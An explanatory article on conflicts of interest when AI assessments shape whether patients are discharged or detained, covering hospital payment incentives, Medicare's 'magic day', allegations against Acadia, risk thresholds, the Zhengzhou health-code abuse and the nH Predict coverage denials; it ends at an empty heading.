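# Conflicts of interest when an AI system's assessment decides whether a patient is released

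## Release decisions and conflicts of interest

A release decision determines whether a patient may leave a hospital, a care pathway or legal detention. Hospitals, insurers and health services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make these decisions, and in a few services the AI's assessment takes effect before any clinician has looked at the case. The organisation that uses the system (the operator) and the company that builds and sells it (the vendor) often gain more from one decision than the other. The system's own record may also be the main evidence that the decision was right.

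An 81-year-old woman who lives alone is in hospital after a hip operation. Her wound is healing and she can reach the bathroom with a walking frame. An AI system reads her chart and lists her as able to go home tomorrow. She wants to go home but is afraid of falling. If she is an American on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, the hospital usually receives a fixed sum for her admission, so another night adds to its costs but not its income. If she goes on to a nursing facility, whoever pays for that care saves money if her stay there is shorter. The AI system's vendor would like to tell future customers that hospitals using its software discharge patients sooner. The public also has a stake, especially patients in the emergency department who are waiting for a bed.

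A patient who has recovered may still not be ready to leave the hospital. *Understanding avoidable hospital days* (Lyle and Kats, 2026) describes how patients at the US hospital group Providence stay on after they are medically stable because they have no place in a nursing facility, no help arranged at home, no transport, or an unresolved question of guardianship. A system that uses only a patient's blood tests could assess her as ready for release when nobody is at home to look after her.

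An AI system's assessment can lead to two kinds of error. Premature release means releasing a patient who still needs care or poses a serious risk. Wrongful detention means keeping a patient who could safely leave, whether on an open or a locked ward. Many systems advise keeping or referring a patient whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes premature release rarer and wrongful detention more common, and raising it does the opposite, so whoever sets the threshold decides how to trade one error against the other. Premature release is also easier to detect. The hospital may find out if a released patient falls at home, but nobody learns how a patient who was kept would have managed there. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an outcome is observed only for patients who received one of the two decisions.

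### Four decisions and their legal force

Discharge ends an episode of care. On a ward it is a medical order, normally given by a doctor, but an adult who can make her own decisions and is not legally detained may leave before the doctor agrees. The order matters more to a patient who wants to stay, because she has no general right to keep a hospital bed once doctors have properly discharged her.

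A patient can be discharged from a referral pathway without ever being admitted to hospital. For example, a family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious mole, and the specialist service sees no sign of cancer and closes the referral. The patient is free to go back to the family doctor, but has little reason to if they take the closure as an all-clear. In England, an AI system called DERM closes some skin cancer referrals without a clinician looking at them first.

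An insurer's decision to stop paying for care does not legally require the patient to leave. The patient may stay and pay the bill, but few people can afford to do so for long, so the decision can still end the stay. The best-known software in this area is nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

Detention means keeping a patient in a place of care against the patient's will under legal powers. Mental health laws allow it in a psychiatric crisis, and public health laws allow it for some infectious diseases, such as tuberculosis. A detained patient who is refused release cannot legally leave, and the authorities can bring back one who does. These laws generally specify who may order detention and give the patient a way to challenge it.

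### What counts as a conflict of interest

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest more exactly than everyday speech does, where the term sounds like an accusation. He separated a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his wording, in which a conflict exists under conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one.

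In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body now called the US National Academy of Medicine, drew on Thompson's work to define a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions. The definition appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Because it requires only a risk, a conflict can exist even if the secondary interest never influences a decision. A doctor whose bonus depends on empty beds has a conflict of interest even if all of that doctor's patients go home on the right day. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, and it need not be large or conscious to have an effect.

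According to the National Academies chapter, most of the people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Many clinical decisions are also close, with decent reasons on either side, so acceptance depends on whether people trust whoever made them. The chapter offers these points in answer to people accused of a conflict, who often say that others should judge their decisions rather than their finances. The points apply well to release decisions, where a vendor can make the same reply by pointing to its product's accuracy.

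A psychiatrist who weighs a patient's liberty against the safety of the patient's family faces a conflict between two primary interests, which the chapter calls a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest. Releasing a patient to free a bed is harder to classify, because it serves a primary interest if the bed is for a sicker patient but a secondary one if the aim is to save money. The decision looks the same from outside in either case, and a hospital can honestly have both aims in mind.

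### Judging one's own case

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before doctors did. The Roman emperor Justinian's code barred anyone from judging their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, reports that this rule seems to have come, in an older Roman code, from a ban on testifying for oneself. A similar problem arises when an AI system's own logs are the proof that it works. In the leading English precedent, Bonham's Case (1610), the court held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed practice could not be judge, enforcer and party at once. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court found that a trial had violated a defendant's rights because the judge had a financial interest in a guilty verdict.

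Vermeule nevertheless calls the rule a half-truth. Many legislatures set their own pay, and courts rule on the limits of their own power. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, and sometimes finding one would sacrifice too much expertise or independence. On this view, we should ask whether a conflict is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. The doctor who knows the 81-year-old best probably works for the hospital that wants her bed, and a stranger would need time to learn what that doctor already knows. The hospital should still look for an independent reviewer, meaning a person or body that can overturn the decision but neither made it nor gains from it, and should weigh the delay and expense of using one.

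### The operator's money, the vendor's sales and self-review

The operator's conflict is the most familiar, and it predates AI. A hospital or insurer that pays for each extra day of care has a reason to prefer an assessment that supports release. Where a hospital earns by the day, it has a financial reason to keep patients instead.

The vendor has a conflict of interest because it has a product to sell. In November 2026 the San Francisco company Ambience Healthcare launched Discharge Readiness, a tool that looks for clinical, operational and social barriers to discharge throughout a hospital stay. Pennic (2026), in *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index*, reports that the company's customers get back an average of three times what they spend, through more accurate coding and greater efficiency, and that the company offers "outcome-aligned" fees. The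 case mix index measures how complex a hospital's patients are, and a higher index generally brings higher payments. Finding out early that a patient has no way to get home also helps the patient. But a vendor whose fee depends on results has an interest in which results count, and a hospital's savings are easier to measure than how a patient fares at home after discharge.

Self-review occurs when the party or system that produced an assessment also checks it. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which governs chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists self-review as a separate threat from self-interest, where a financial or other interest sways judgement. The self-review threat is the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement on which the present work relies. That judgement may be the accountant's own or that of a colleague in the same firm or employing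 organisation. A self-review threat can exist even when nobody stands to gain.

In Thompson's terms, software cannot have a conflict of interest, because a program has no secondary interest of its own. The people who decide what it predicts, which data it learns from and what threshold it uses do have such interests, and their choices apply to every later patient. If a hospital sets the threshold with its bed costs in mind, the software will apply that preference even when no manager is present. Self-review applies to software more directly, because if an operator uses the same model to check its earlier assessment, any gap in the data or flaw in the model that caused a mistake the first time is likely to be there the second time.

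### How much authority the AI has

How much these conflicts matter depends on what happens between the AI's output and the patient's release. When the AI is advisory, it supplies information and a clinician decides. Fraser Health, a public health authority in British Columbia, has a model of this kind. According to Megan White of its communications staff, the model shows hospital staff which patients could be ready to go home within 24 hours, because clinicians' own estimates at morning rounds can be inaccurate.

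The AI has more weight when it proposes a decision for a clinician to sign. The clinician does a second read, which means reviewing a case the AI has already assessed, and then approves or rejects the proposal. The decision is legally the clinician's, but in practice much depends on how closely the clinician looks, because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The accountants' code contains a warning about the same bias.

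Autonomous discharge means releasing a patient from care on an AI system's assessment, with no clinician looking at the case first. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, count a system as autonomous if it analyses a particular patient's data without needing a clinician's input at the time, it produces an output that someone is meant to act on, and no human has to review that output before anyone acts on it.

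A system's degree of authority can change without any change to its software. Brown and Yamoah describe semi-autonomous systems whose outputs people may act on without review because they lack staff or time. They also describe systems built to run without expert readers. CAD4TB, which looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, can work at remote sites in countries such as Tanzania with no trained reader present. An early validation there gave it an area under the curve of 0.84, which means it scores a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 84% of the time. A patient it wrongly clears may go home with active, untreated tuberculosis and be able to infect others. Without the software, such places often have no one to read the X-rays, so the error rate alone does not show that using it is a mistake.

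### Hospital use in late 2026

In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, reported in Cardinal News' *Healthcare providers say AI helps them focus on patients* (2026), about 81% of physicians said they used AI for tasks such as searching research, triaging patients and writing discharge instructions. Writing discharge instructions is different from deciding whether to discharge the patient. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025. They concluded that healthcare "agents", systems sold as able to act by themselves, work under near-total human oversight in practice. The interviews are about a year old, and such a small sample may not represent every hospital. US states have also been limiting autonomous clinical decisions by AI, as Silverboard, Barrera and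 Ryan (2026) report in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

It can be hard to tell what a tool does from the way people describe it. Sentara Health, a non-profit group with 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, announced in October 2026 that it was using AI to assist with patient monitoring and discharges, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge timelines* (2026). The system is Regard, which its co-founder says more than 150 hospitals use. The article describes a tool that helps physicians and case managers get through patients' charts, though the headline makes Regard sound like software that sets discharge dates.

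Accounts from 2023 and 2025 describe Regard drafting and summarising, and none mentions it setting a discharge date or discharging patients. In a 2023 press release, Regard wrote that clinicians review, edit and sign each diagnosis it recommends. Joseph Evans, then Sentara's chief health information officer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Sentara Health Sees ROI From AI-Based Chart Review in Its Hospitals* (2025) that Regard reads the whole chart in seconds and drafts an assessment with citations, which the clinician accepts or rejects item by item. Regard also summarises discharge notes, which Evans said in MedCity News' *Sentara Health Scales Its Use of Regard's AI Following Strong ROI* (2025) makes clinicians "editors rather than authors". On present evidence, clinicians still make the decision to discharge, but it is less clear whether the use announced in October 2026 includes a predicted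 discharge date for staff to consider.

A drafting tool can still involve all three conflicts. Evans told Healthcare Innovation that Sentara usually earns back at least twice what it spends on Regard, and sometimes four times. MedCity News attributes the return mainly to better coding and documentation. A hospital can be paid more when a note records "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" instead of "congestive heart failure". Evans added that fuller coding also affects how a hospital's lengths of stay and deaths compare with the expected figures. Those expected figures are higher when patients are recorded as more complex. The fuller diagnosis may well be correct, but a product that the hospital buys partly for its financial return is helping to write the record that others use to judge the hospital's care.

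At Sentara, an advisory programme reviews each AI system, four executives make the final decision on approval, and the programme then monitors the system's performance for changes. These checks provide more than a vendor's assurance, but they are still self-review by the accountants' definition, because the executives and the programme are part of the organisation that profits from the system.

### Whether any AI detains patients

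There is no confirmed example of an AI system that detains patients by its own decision, and none of the systems described above does so. This is weak evidence that none exists, because Aránguiz Dias and colleagues asked about healthcare agents in general, and Brown and Yamoah studied screening and triage. Neither study was a search of psychiatric hospitals or quarantine services.

The law gives reason to doubt that an AI system could itself decide whether a patient is released, at least in some countries. In England, detaining someone for psychiatric treatment requires recommendations from two doctors and a formal application, usually by a specially approved mental health professional. Software cannot legally make either the recommendations or the application. But these people could rely on its risk estimate, and a refusal to release based on that estimate would be as binding on the patient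 as any other.

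## How money and institutional interests shape the assessment

Economists and psychologists have measured how much financial and institutional interests affect people's decisions. Their findings matter for AI systems because developers train them on records that hospital staff wrote, and because the organisation with the financial interest usually decides how to use the output.

### What a payment rule rewards

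Suppose a hospital receives a fixed $12,000 for treating the 81-year-old woman's hip, and each night she stays costs it $1,000. The hospital keeps $7,000 if she leaves after five nights and $4,000 if she leaves after eight. Her departure also frees a bed for another patient, who brings another payment.

Suppose instead that the hospital receives $1,300 a night. After costs, five nights leave it with $1,500 and eight nights with $2,400, so it earns more if she stays longer. This holds whenever the daily rate is higher than the cost of the extra day. The incentive tends to be strongest near the end of a stay, because a recovering patient usually needs fewer tests and less nursing while the daily rate remains the same.

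Hospitals don't have to act on the incentive under either payment rule. Doctors have duties to their patients, lawsuits are expensive, and Medicare cuts its payments to hospitals where too many patients with certain conditions are readmitted. Measuring how much payment affects discharge decisions is also hard, because sicker patients stay longer and cost more. Researchers need a case in which the payment changes abruptly while the patient's health stays the same.

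### The "magic day" in long-term care hospitals

Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Patient Discharge*, found such a case in US long-term care hospitals, which treat seriously ill people for an average of more than 25 days. General hospitals often lose money on patients who stay a long time, because Medicare pays them a fixed sum per stay. Both hospitals gain when a general hospital transfers such a patient to a long-term care hospital, because the first frees a bed and the second collects a new payment.

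The second payment is also much larger. In 2014 the standard Medicare payment for a patient with a respiratory illness who needed prolonged ventilation was $80,098 at a long-term care hospital and $30,480 at a general one. To discourage needless transfers, Medicare pays the full amount only if the patient stays past a set day, which is five-sixths of the geometric mean stay for that diagnosis (an average that gives less weight to very long stays). The payment rises gradually before that day and jumps on what people in the industry call the "magic day".

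Between 2005 and 2010, hospitals had a financial incentive to keep ventilated patients until day 29. Eliason and colleagues calculate that Medicare paid an average of $47,538 for a patient who left on day 28 and $78,530 for one who stayed until day 29, which turned the hospital's average loss of about $1,400 into a profit of about $28,300. The hospital received nothing more after that, and by about day 45 the cost of further care had used up the profit. A hospital interested only in money would keep every such patient until day 29 and release them as soon as possible afterwards, even if they had been ready to leave on day 22 or still needed care on day 30.

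Medicare's records from 2004 to 2013 fit this pattern. The hospitals discharged 25.7% of patients in the three days after qualifying for the full payment, and 6.8% in the three days before.

Several comparisons count against recovery as the explanation for the spike in discharges on the magic day, even though Medicare bases that day on how long patients with each diagnosis usually stay. In 2002, before Medicare introduced the jump in payment, there was no spike. The magic day for ventilated patients moved from day 30 in 2004 to day 27 in 2013, and the spike moved with it. Hospitals sent 6.1 times as many of these patients home on the magic day as on the day before, but deaths, which a hospital cannot schedule, were equally common on both days. The spike was also larger when the jump in payment was larger. A patient was about eight times as likely to leave on the magic day as on the day before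 if the jump was worth about $30,000 to the hospital, but about four times as likely if it was worth $9,000.

The effect was also larger at for-profit hospitals, which discharged 9.2 times as many ventilated patients on the magic day as on the day before, compared with 4.6 times at non-profit hospitals. When one of the two dominant chains bought a hospital, the hospital's ratio rose from 8.7 to 15.1 on average. The medical judgement of individual doctors can't easily explain that rise, which suggests that the new owners brought a discharge policy with them. The effect was about 27% larger for Black patients than for white patients, even after allowing for differences between hospitals.

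Eliason and colleagues cite press reports that suggest how this worked in practice. According to a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* article, staff discussed treatment plans "armed with printouts from a computer tracking system" that listed the date on which the payment for each patient would jump. Some managers' bonuses depended partly on how many patients left at or near that date. In 2007 a Medicare inspector found that a case manager at a Kansas hospital had refused to discharge a patient even though the patient's doctor and family wanted the discharge. The hospital had calculated that it would lose $3,853.52. The tracking system showed staff the hospital's financial interest while they were making decisions about patients, though it did not predict anyone's health.

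To estimate what would happen under other payment rules, the authors built a model in which the hospital decides each day whether to keep the patient. They write the value of keeping the patient on day *t* as

*u*ₜ = *λ*ₜ + *α p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the payment for that day, *α* is the weight the hospital gives to payment, and *λ*ₜ covers everything else, including the cost of care and the benefit to the patient. If hospitals ignored payment, *α* would be zero. The authors estimated it from the discharge records and then changed the payments. Without the financial incentive of the magic day, the model has patients leaving about a week earlier on average, which would save Medicare more than $500 million a year across the nine most common diagnosis groups. They also tried paying hospitals their costs plus 5%. The spike disappeared, but patients stayed even longer than under the existing rule, because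 every day now earned a profit.

The study does not establish how much harm this did to patients. A parallel study by Einav and colleagues found no evidence that the practice made patients more likely to die within 30 or 90 days of leaving. Neither study shows whether the extra days in hospital led to more infections or medical errors. Even without infections or errors, an unnecessary week in hospital is a burden on someone who wants to go home.

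### Allegations against Acadia Healthcare

Payment by the day matters more in psychiatric hospitals, because they can legally hold some patients against their will. Acadia Healthcare, one of the largest US chains of psychiatric hospitals, has been accused of keeping patients to make money.

*Acadia Healthcare Company Inc. to Pay $19.85M to Settle Allegations*, a September 2024 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida, describes Acadia's settlement with the federal government and four states. The Justice Department had alleged that between 2014 and 2017 Acadia knowingly billed public insurance programmes for inpatient psychiatric care that was not medically necessary. It alleged that Acadia admitted people who did not qualify for inpatient treatment, failed to discharge patients who no longer needed it, and had "improper and excessive lengths of stay".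 It also alleged that poor staffing led to assaults, escapes and suicides. Three former employees started the case in 2017 with whistleblower lawsuits.

Acadia denied these allegations in the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, and the government did not concede that they were unfounded. Both sides said they settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and expense of a lawsuit. The settlement therefore does not establish whether Acadia kept any patients too long or, if it did, how many.

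Acadia later reached a $179 million settlement with investors, who had accused it of misrepresenting the quality of its patient care and its staffing levels, among other things. Bloomberg Law's *Acadia's $179 Million Investor Class Deal Gets Court Sendoff* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval on April 29, 2026, and that Acadia again denied wrongdoing. The investors' settlement was about nine times the size of the governments', and neither provided any money for patients whom Acadia might have kept too long.

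Two other matters, both unresolved at the last report, bear more directly on length of stay. One is a newer investor lawsuit, described in Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc. (NASDAQ: ACHC) Securities Fraud Class Action*. It alleges that Acadia's business model centred on holding vulnerable people against their will, including when there was no medical need. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, which allows it to go ahead but does not establish that its claims are true. The other is a criminal investigation by the Justice Department into admissions, length of stay and billing. Acadia told investors in its report for the quarter ending June 2026 that it was cooperating and that its own internal investigation had not yet reached any findings.

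Journalists have made stronger claims than any court about hospitals holding patients for financial reasons. KFF Health News' *Investigation Says Acadia Healthcare Lures, Traps Psychiatric Patients* summarises a September 2024 *New York Times* investigation, which found that Acadia had held patients when it was not medically necessary. *How Acadia, a leading hospital chain, reportedly traps patients*, by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, quotes the newspaper's report that more than 50 current and former executives and staff said Acadia often held patients for financial rather than medical reasons. According to the newspaper, Acadia charged $2,200 a day for some patients, and employees said it had exaggerated patients' symptoms to persuade insurers to cover longer stays.

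The case against Acadia rests on testimony and documents, which are weaker evidence of a general pattern than the long-term care study. This is partly because a jump in payment on a known day produces a spike in the records that an economist can find, while a flat daily rate only makes stays somewhat longer than they should be. A hospital can always explain those longer stays by saying that its patients were sicker.

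### Experts who know which side hired them

The allegations against Acadia describe deliberate conduct, but an interest can also affect people who are trying to be fair. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. These experts assess the risk that an offender will commit another crime, and their assessments can determine whether the offender goes free.

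*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which researchers offered experienced experts a two-day training workshop in return for paid consulting work. Weeks later the experts came back, met a real lawyer and all scored the same four files of sexually violent offenders, using two standard risk instruments. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

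Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

The researchers also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as might happen in court. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Boccaccini says that if scores on one instrument differed only through normal variation, the prosecution expert's score should be more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairings. It was in 29% of them. The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions and so leaves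 less to the expert's judgement.

The researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were working for, so this gap cannot come from lawyers hiring experts who already agree with them, as it could in a real trial. The experts were paid to review files, and their pay did not depend on their scores. Knowing who the client was seems to have shifted the scores of some experts, but not all. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests some reasons, including feeling part of the client's team and unconsciously focusing on evidence that supports the client.

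Unlike an expert in a trial, a hospital psychiatrist may face no opposing side and knows the patient from more than a file. But the psychiatrist works for an organisation that may prefer one answer, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that professional training and a standard scoring form are enough to keep that preference from influencing the assessment.

### What the model learns to predict

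A conventional risk model would have scored those four files the same way whichever side paid. This is an advantage over human experts and a good reason to consider using such a model. However, people with their own interests decide what the model learns, write the records it uses, and act on its output.

Developers first choose which outcome the model should predict. They would like to predict whether a patient is ready to leave, but hospitals do not record readiness as a plain fact. Hospitals do record when the patient left, and a model trained to predict that date learns how hospitals have behaved, including any effect of money on their behaviour.

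In 2013, 1.4% of ventilated patients in long-term care hospitals left on day 26 and 10.2% left on day 27, the "magic day" under Medicare's payment rule. A model trained on those records to predict who will go home tomorrow would have correctly learned that a patient's chance of leaving rises about sevenfold overnight. When tested against the records, it would probably have been more accurate than a model that used only the state of the patient's lungs. Staff would then have seen a list of patients "likely to be ready" on day 27, with nothing on the screen to show that the payment rule had put them there. The model could also have learned the difference in discharges between Black and white patients.

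The same concern applies to the forecasts that insurers get from nH Predict. A past patient's care may have ended because the patient recovered, or because the insurer stopped paying.

A developer could instead train the model to predict harm, such as whether the patient returns to hospital within 30 days. This is closer to what matters to the patient, but it counts only the error of releasing someone too early. An operator could therefore reduce the number of recorded errors by keeping more patients in hospital, which would suit a hospital that is paid by the day. A third option is to train the model on clinicians' judgements of whether past patients were ready for release. But these clinicians, like the experts in the experiment, know who they work for, and that could influence their judgements.

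### The records behind the estimate

Even if the outcome is well chosen, an AI system that reads a patient's chart has no information about the patient beyond what staff recorded there. Hospitals can earn more by recording a more serious diagnosis, as with the heart failure codes at Sentara, and an insurer may pay for a longer stay if the chart describes worse symptoms.

If a hospital exaggerates its patients' symptoms, as former Acadia staff allege, a model trained elsewhere on accurate charts would overestimate those patients' risk and recommend keeping people who could leave. The hospital could then cite the model as independent support for a long stay, even though the model's assessment was based on what the hospital wrote.

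Exaggerated charts can also make a model rate risk too low. If a developer trains a model on these charts and on accurate records of what happened afterwards, it will learn that alarming symptoms are a weak sign of danger, because the patients charted with them usually did well. At a hospital with accurate charts, it would then underestimate the risk for patients who really are in danger. One hospital's financial interest could therefore lead to premature releases at another hospital that does not share it, and staff there would have little chance of tracing the cause.

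### How the threshold turns risk into a decision

Even if a model estimates risk perfectly, someone has to choose the threshold for release, and the right choice depends on how bad it is to wrongly release a patient or wrongly keep one.

Let *p* be the estimated probability that a patient is unsafe to release. Let *H* be the harm from releasing an unsafe patient, and *D* the cost of holding a safe one. Releasing the patient is a mistake only if the patient is unsafe, so the expected cost of release is *pH*. Holding the patient is a mistake only if the patient is safe, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better choice when

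*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*

and rearranging this gives the threshold rule: release if

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If releasing an unsafe patient is 19 times as bad as holding a safe one (*H* = 19 and *D* = 1), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. These numbers are only an illustration, and people could reasonably argue for others.

An operator might set the threshold according to its own gains and losses. A hospital that is paid by the day gains some income when it holds a safe patient, so it may set *D* at only 0.25. Its threshold is then 0.25/19.25, or about 1.3%. A hospital that loses money each day it holds a patient may set *D* at 4, which gives a threshold of 4/23, or about 17.4%. The table shows what each hospital would do with two patients whose estimated risks are 3% and 10%.

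| Operator | *D* | Threshold | Patient at 3% risk | Patient at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns money each day | 0.25 | 1.3% | Keep | Keep |
| Counts only the cost to the patient | 1 | 5% | Release | Keep |
| Loses money each day | 4 | 17.4% | Release | Release |

The model is the same in all three rows and gives each patient the same estimate. Its published accuracy may also be the same, because some measures, such as the area under the curve, do not depend on the threshold. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote the same figure to all three hospitals.

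Patients are worse off when a hospital's finances change who is released. The original values assign 19 to each released patient who comes to harm and 1 to each safe patient who is held. Among 100 patients at 10% risk, releasing everyone harms 10, for a total harm score of 190, while keeping everyone holds 90 safe patients, for a score of 90. Keeping them does less harm, but the hospital that loses money each day releases them. At 3% risk, releasing all 100 scores 57 and keeping them scores 97, but the hospital that earns by the day keeps them.

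An operator may also misjudge *H*. If a released patient falls ill at home and another hospital treats them, the first hospital may bear little of the cost. If it fears a lawsuit or a scandal, it may count the harm as greater than what the patient actually suffers. Only the ratio of *H* to *D* affects the threshold, so different distortions can produce the same threshold. A hospital that counts *D* as 1 but *H* as only 4.75 would also choose 17.4%.

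An outsider who knows the threshold can work out how it weighs the harm of an unsafe release (*H*) against the harm of an unnecessary hold (*D*), because *H*/*D* equals (1 − threshold)/threshold. A threshold of 5% treats one unsafe release as being as bad as 19 unnecessary holds. At 1.3% the figure is about 76, and at 17.4% it is a little under five. The outsider cannot infer the motive from the ratio, since a hospital could choose the same threshold to free beds for sicker patients or to save money.

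The rule also assumes, for simplicity, that the risk estimates are accurate, that every unsafe release is equally harmful, and that the only choices are to release or to hold. A hospital can often do something in between, such as sending the patient home with a nurse's visit the next morning. This reduces the risk of release and may make the dispute over the threshold unnecessary for that patient.

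### Changing the output directly

A person with enough access can override the model's answer. This happened in 2022 with China's COVID-19 health codes in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Each person had a code in a phone app. A green code allowed entry to public places, while a person with a red code had to quarantine and could not freely use public venues or transport. Officials were supposed to give red codes only to infected people and their close contacts.

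In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. When customers began travelling to the province to protest, their health codes suddenly turned from green to red, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). One woman told Sixth Tone that four relatives registered in her household had also received red codes (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*).

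The city's discipline authorities investigated and confirmed the abuse. According to the state-run China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, two officials in the city's epidemic control centre decided to turn the codes red and asked three others to do it, including a deputy manager at the city's big data company. They gave red codes to 1,317 bank customers, of whom 446 had arrived in Henan and 871 were outside the province.

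The misuse of the health code shows how an institution can use a health assessment to confine people for an unrelated purpose, although the code was not a medical AI system. The officials did this without having to change the rules for assessing infection or persuade a doctor to make a false diagnosis. The false red codes looked the same as genuine ones in the app, so the guards and ticket inspectors who checked them had no reason to doubt them.

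The scheme came to light because the victims knew they had followed the COVID-19 rules and discovered that others with red codes were customers of the same banks. After wide media coverage, the codes turned green again. Patients on a ward would find it much harder to notice an altered risk score, because they rarely see their own scores, let alone those of others. An unannounced change to the threshold would be even harder to detect, since each patient's score would remain correct.

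The official who led the decision lost his posts, his deputy was demoted, and the other three received demerits. These were party and administrative penalties. The investigation's announcement did not explain how the officials obtained the bank customers' details, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The punishments do not seem to have ended the problem. In July 2022, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* reported that more depositors' codes had turned red. Many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

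## How a predicted length of stay becomes an end date

An insurer can benefit from a predicted length of stay by telling its staff to make patients' stays match it. The insurer doesn't have to alter the prediction, whereas the officials in Zhengzhou had to falsify health codes to get the result they wanted. The best-documented case of an insurer using predictions this way involves nH Predict, which forecasts how long patients will stay in skilled nursing facilities (nursing homes that provide daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay). Its vendor, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

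Much of the evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. More comes from a Senate investigation and from the Lokken lawsuit, which patients and their families brought against UnitedHealth.

### Who gains from a shorter stay

nH Predict's customers are Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so each day a member spends in a nursing facility reduces what the insurer keeps. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

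The vendor, naviHealth, had a similar interest from the start. STAT reports that it offered to manage patients' care for 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. UnitedHealth bought the company for $2.5 billion in May 2020, which put the vendor and its largest customer under one owner. Managers there later reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care.

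Some of those savings may have come from cutting unnecessary care. For decades nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for days of care that patients didn't need. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A shorter stay alone is therefore not evidence of harm.

### From the patient's data to a notice

A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's main diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions from a menu, such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet and whether the patient can understand a newspaper. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. Within minutes it estimates the length of stay, how much therapy the patient will need, and how much help the patient will need afterwards. It estimated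 17 days for one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

Like any forecast based on past stays, that predicted length of stay reflects more than patients' health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that family support and what patients can afford also affect it. Even if the estimate is right on average, many patients will recover more slowly than average.

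UnitedHealth Group describes the next steps in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in the Lokken case. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose dates for reviewing whether Medicare's rules still cover the stay. On a review date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Coordinators cannot deny coverage themselves. In early 2026, naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

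If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date payment will end. The patient can appeal, leave, or stay and risk having to pay the bill. In a training document, naviHealth told coordinators to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient.

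Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin who lived alone, went through this process in 2019 after shattering her shoulder. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes recorded severe pain and showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Her records also show that two days before the denial, a physician working as a medical director at naviHealth cited the software's estimate when concluding that she no longer qualified. Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealthcare, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth. A federal judge later called the decision to end coverage "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

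Dolores Millam, who was insured by UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a stay of 15 days. A few days after the predicted date, notice arrived that payment had ended. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

### The 1% target

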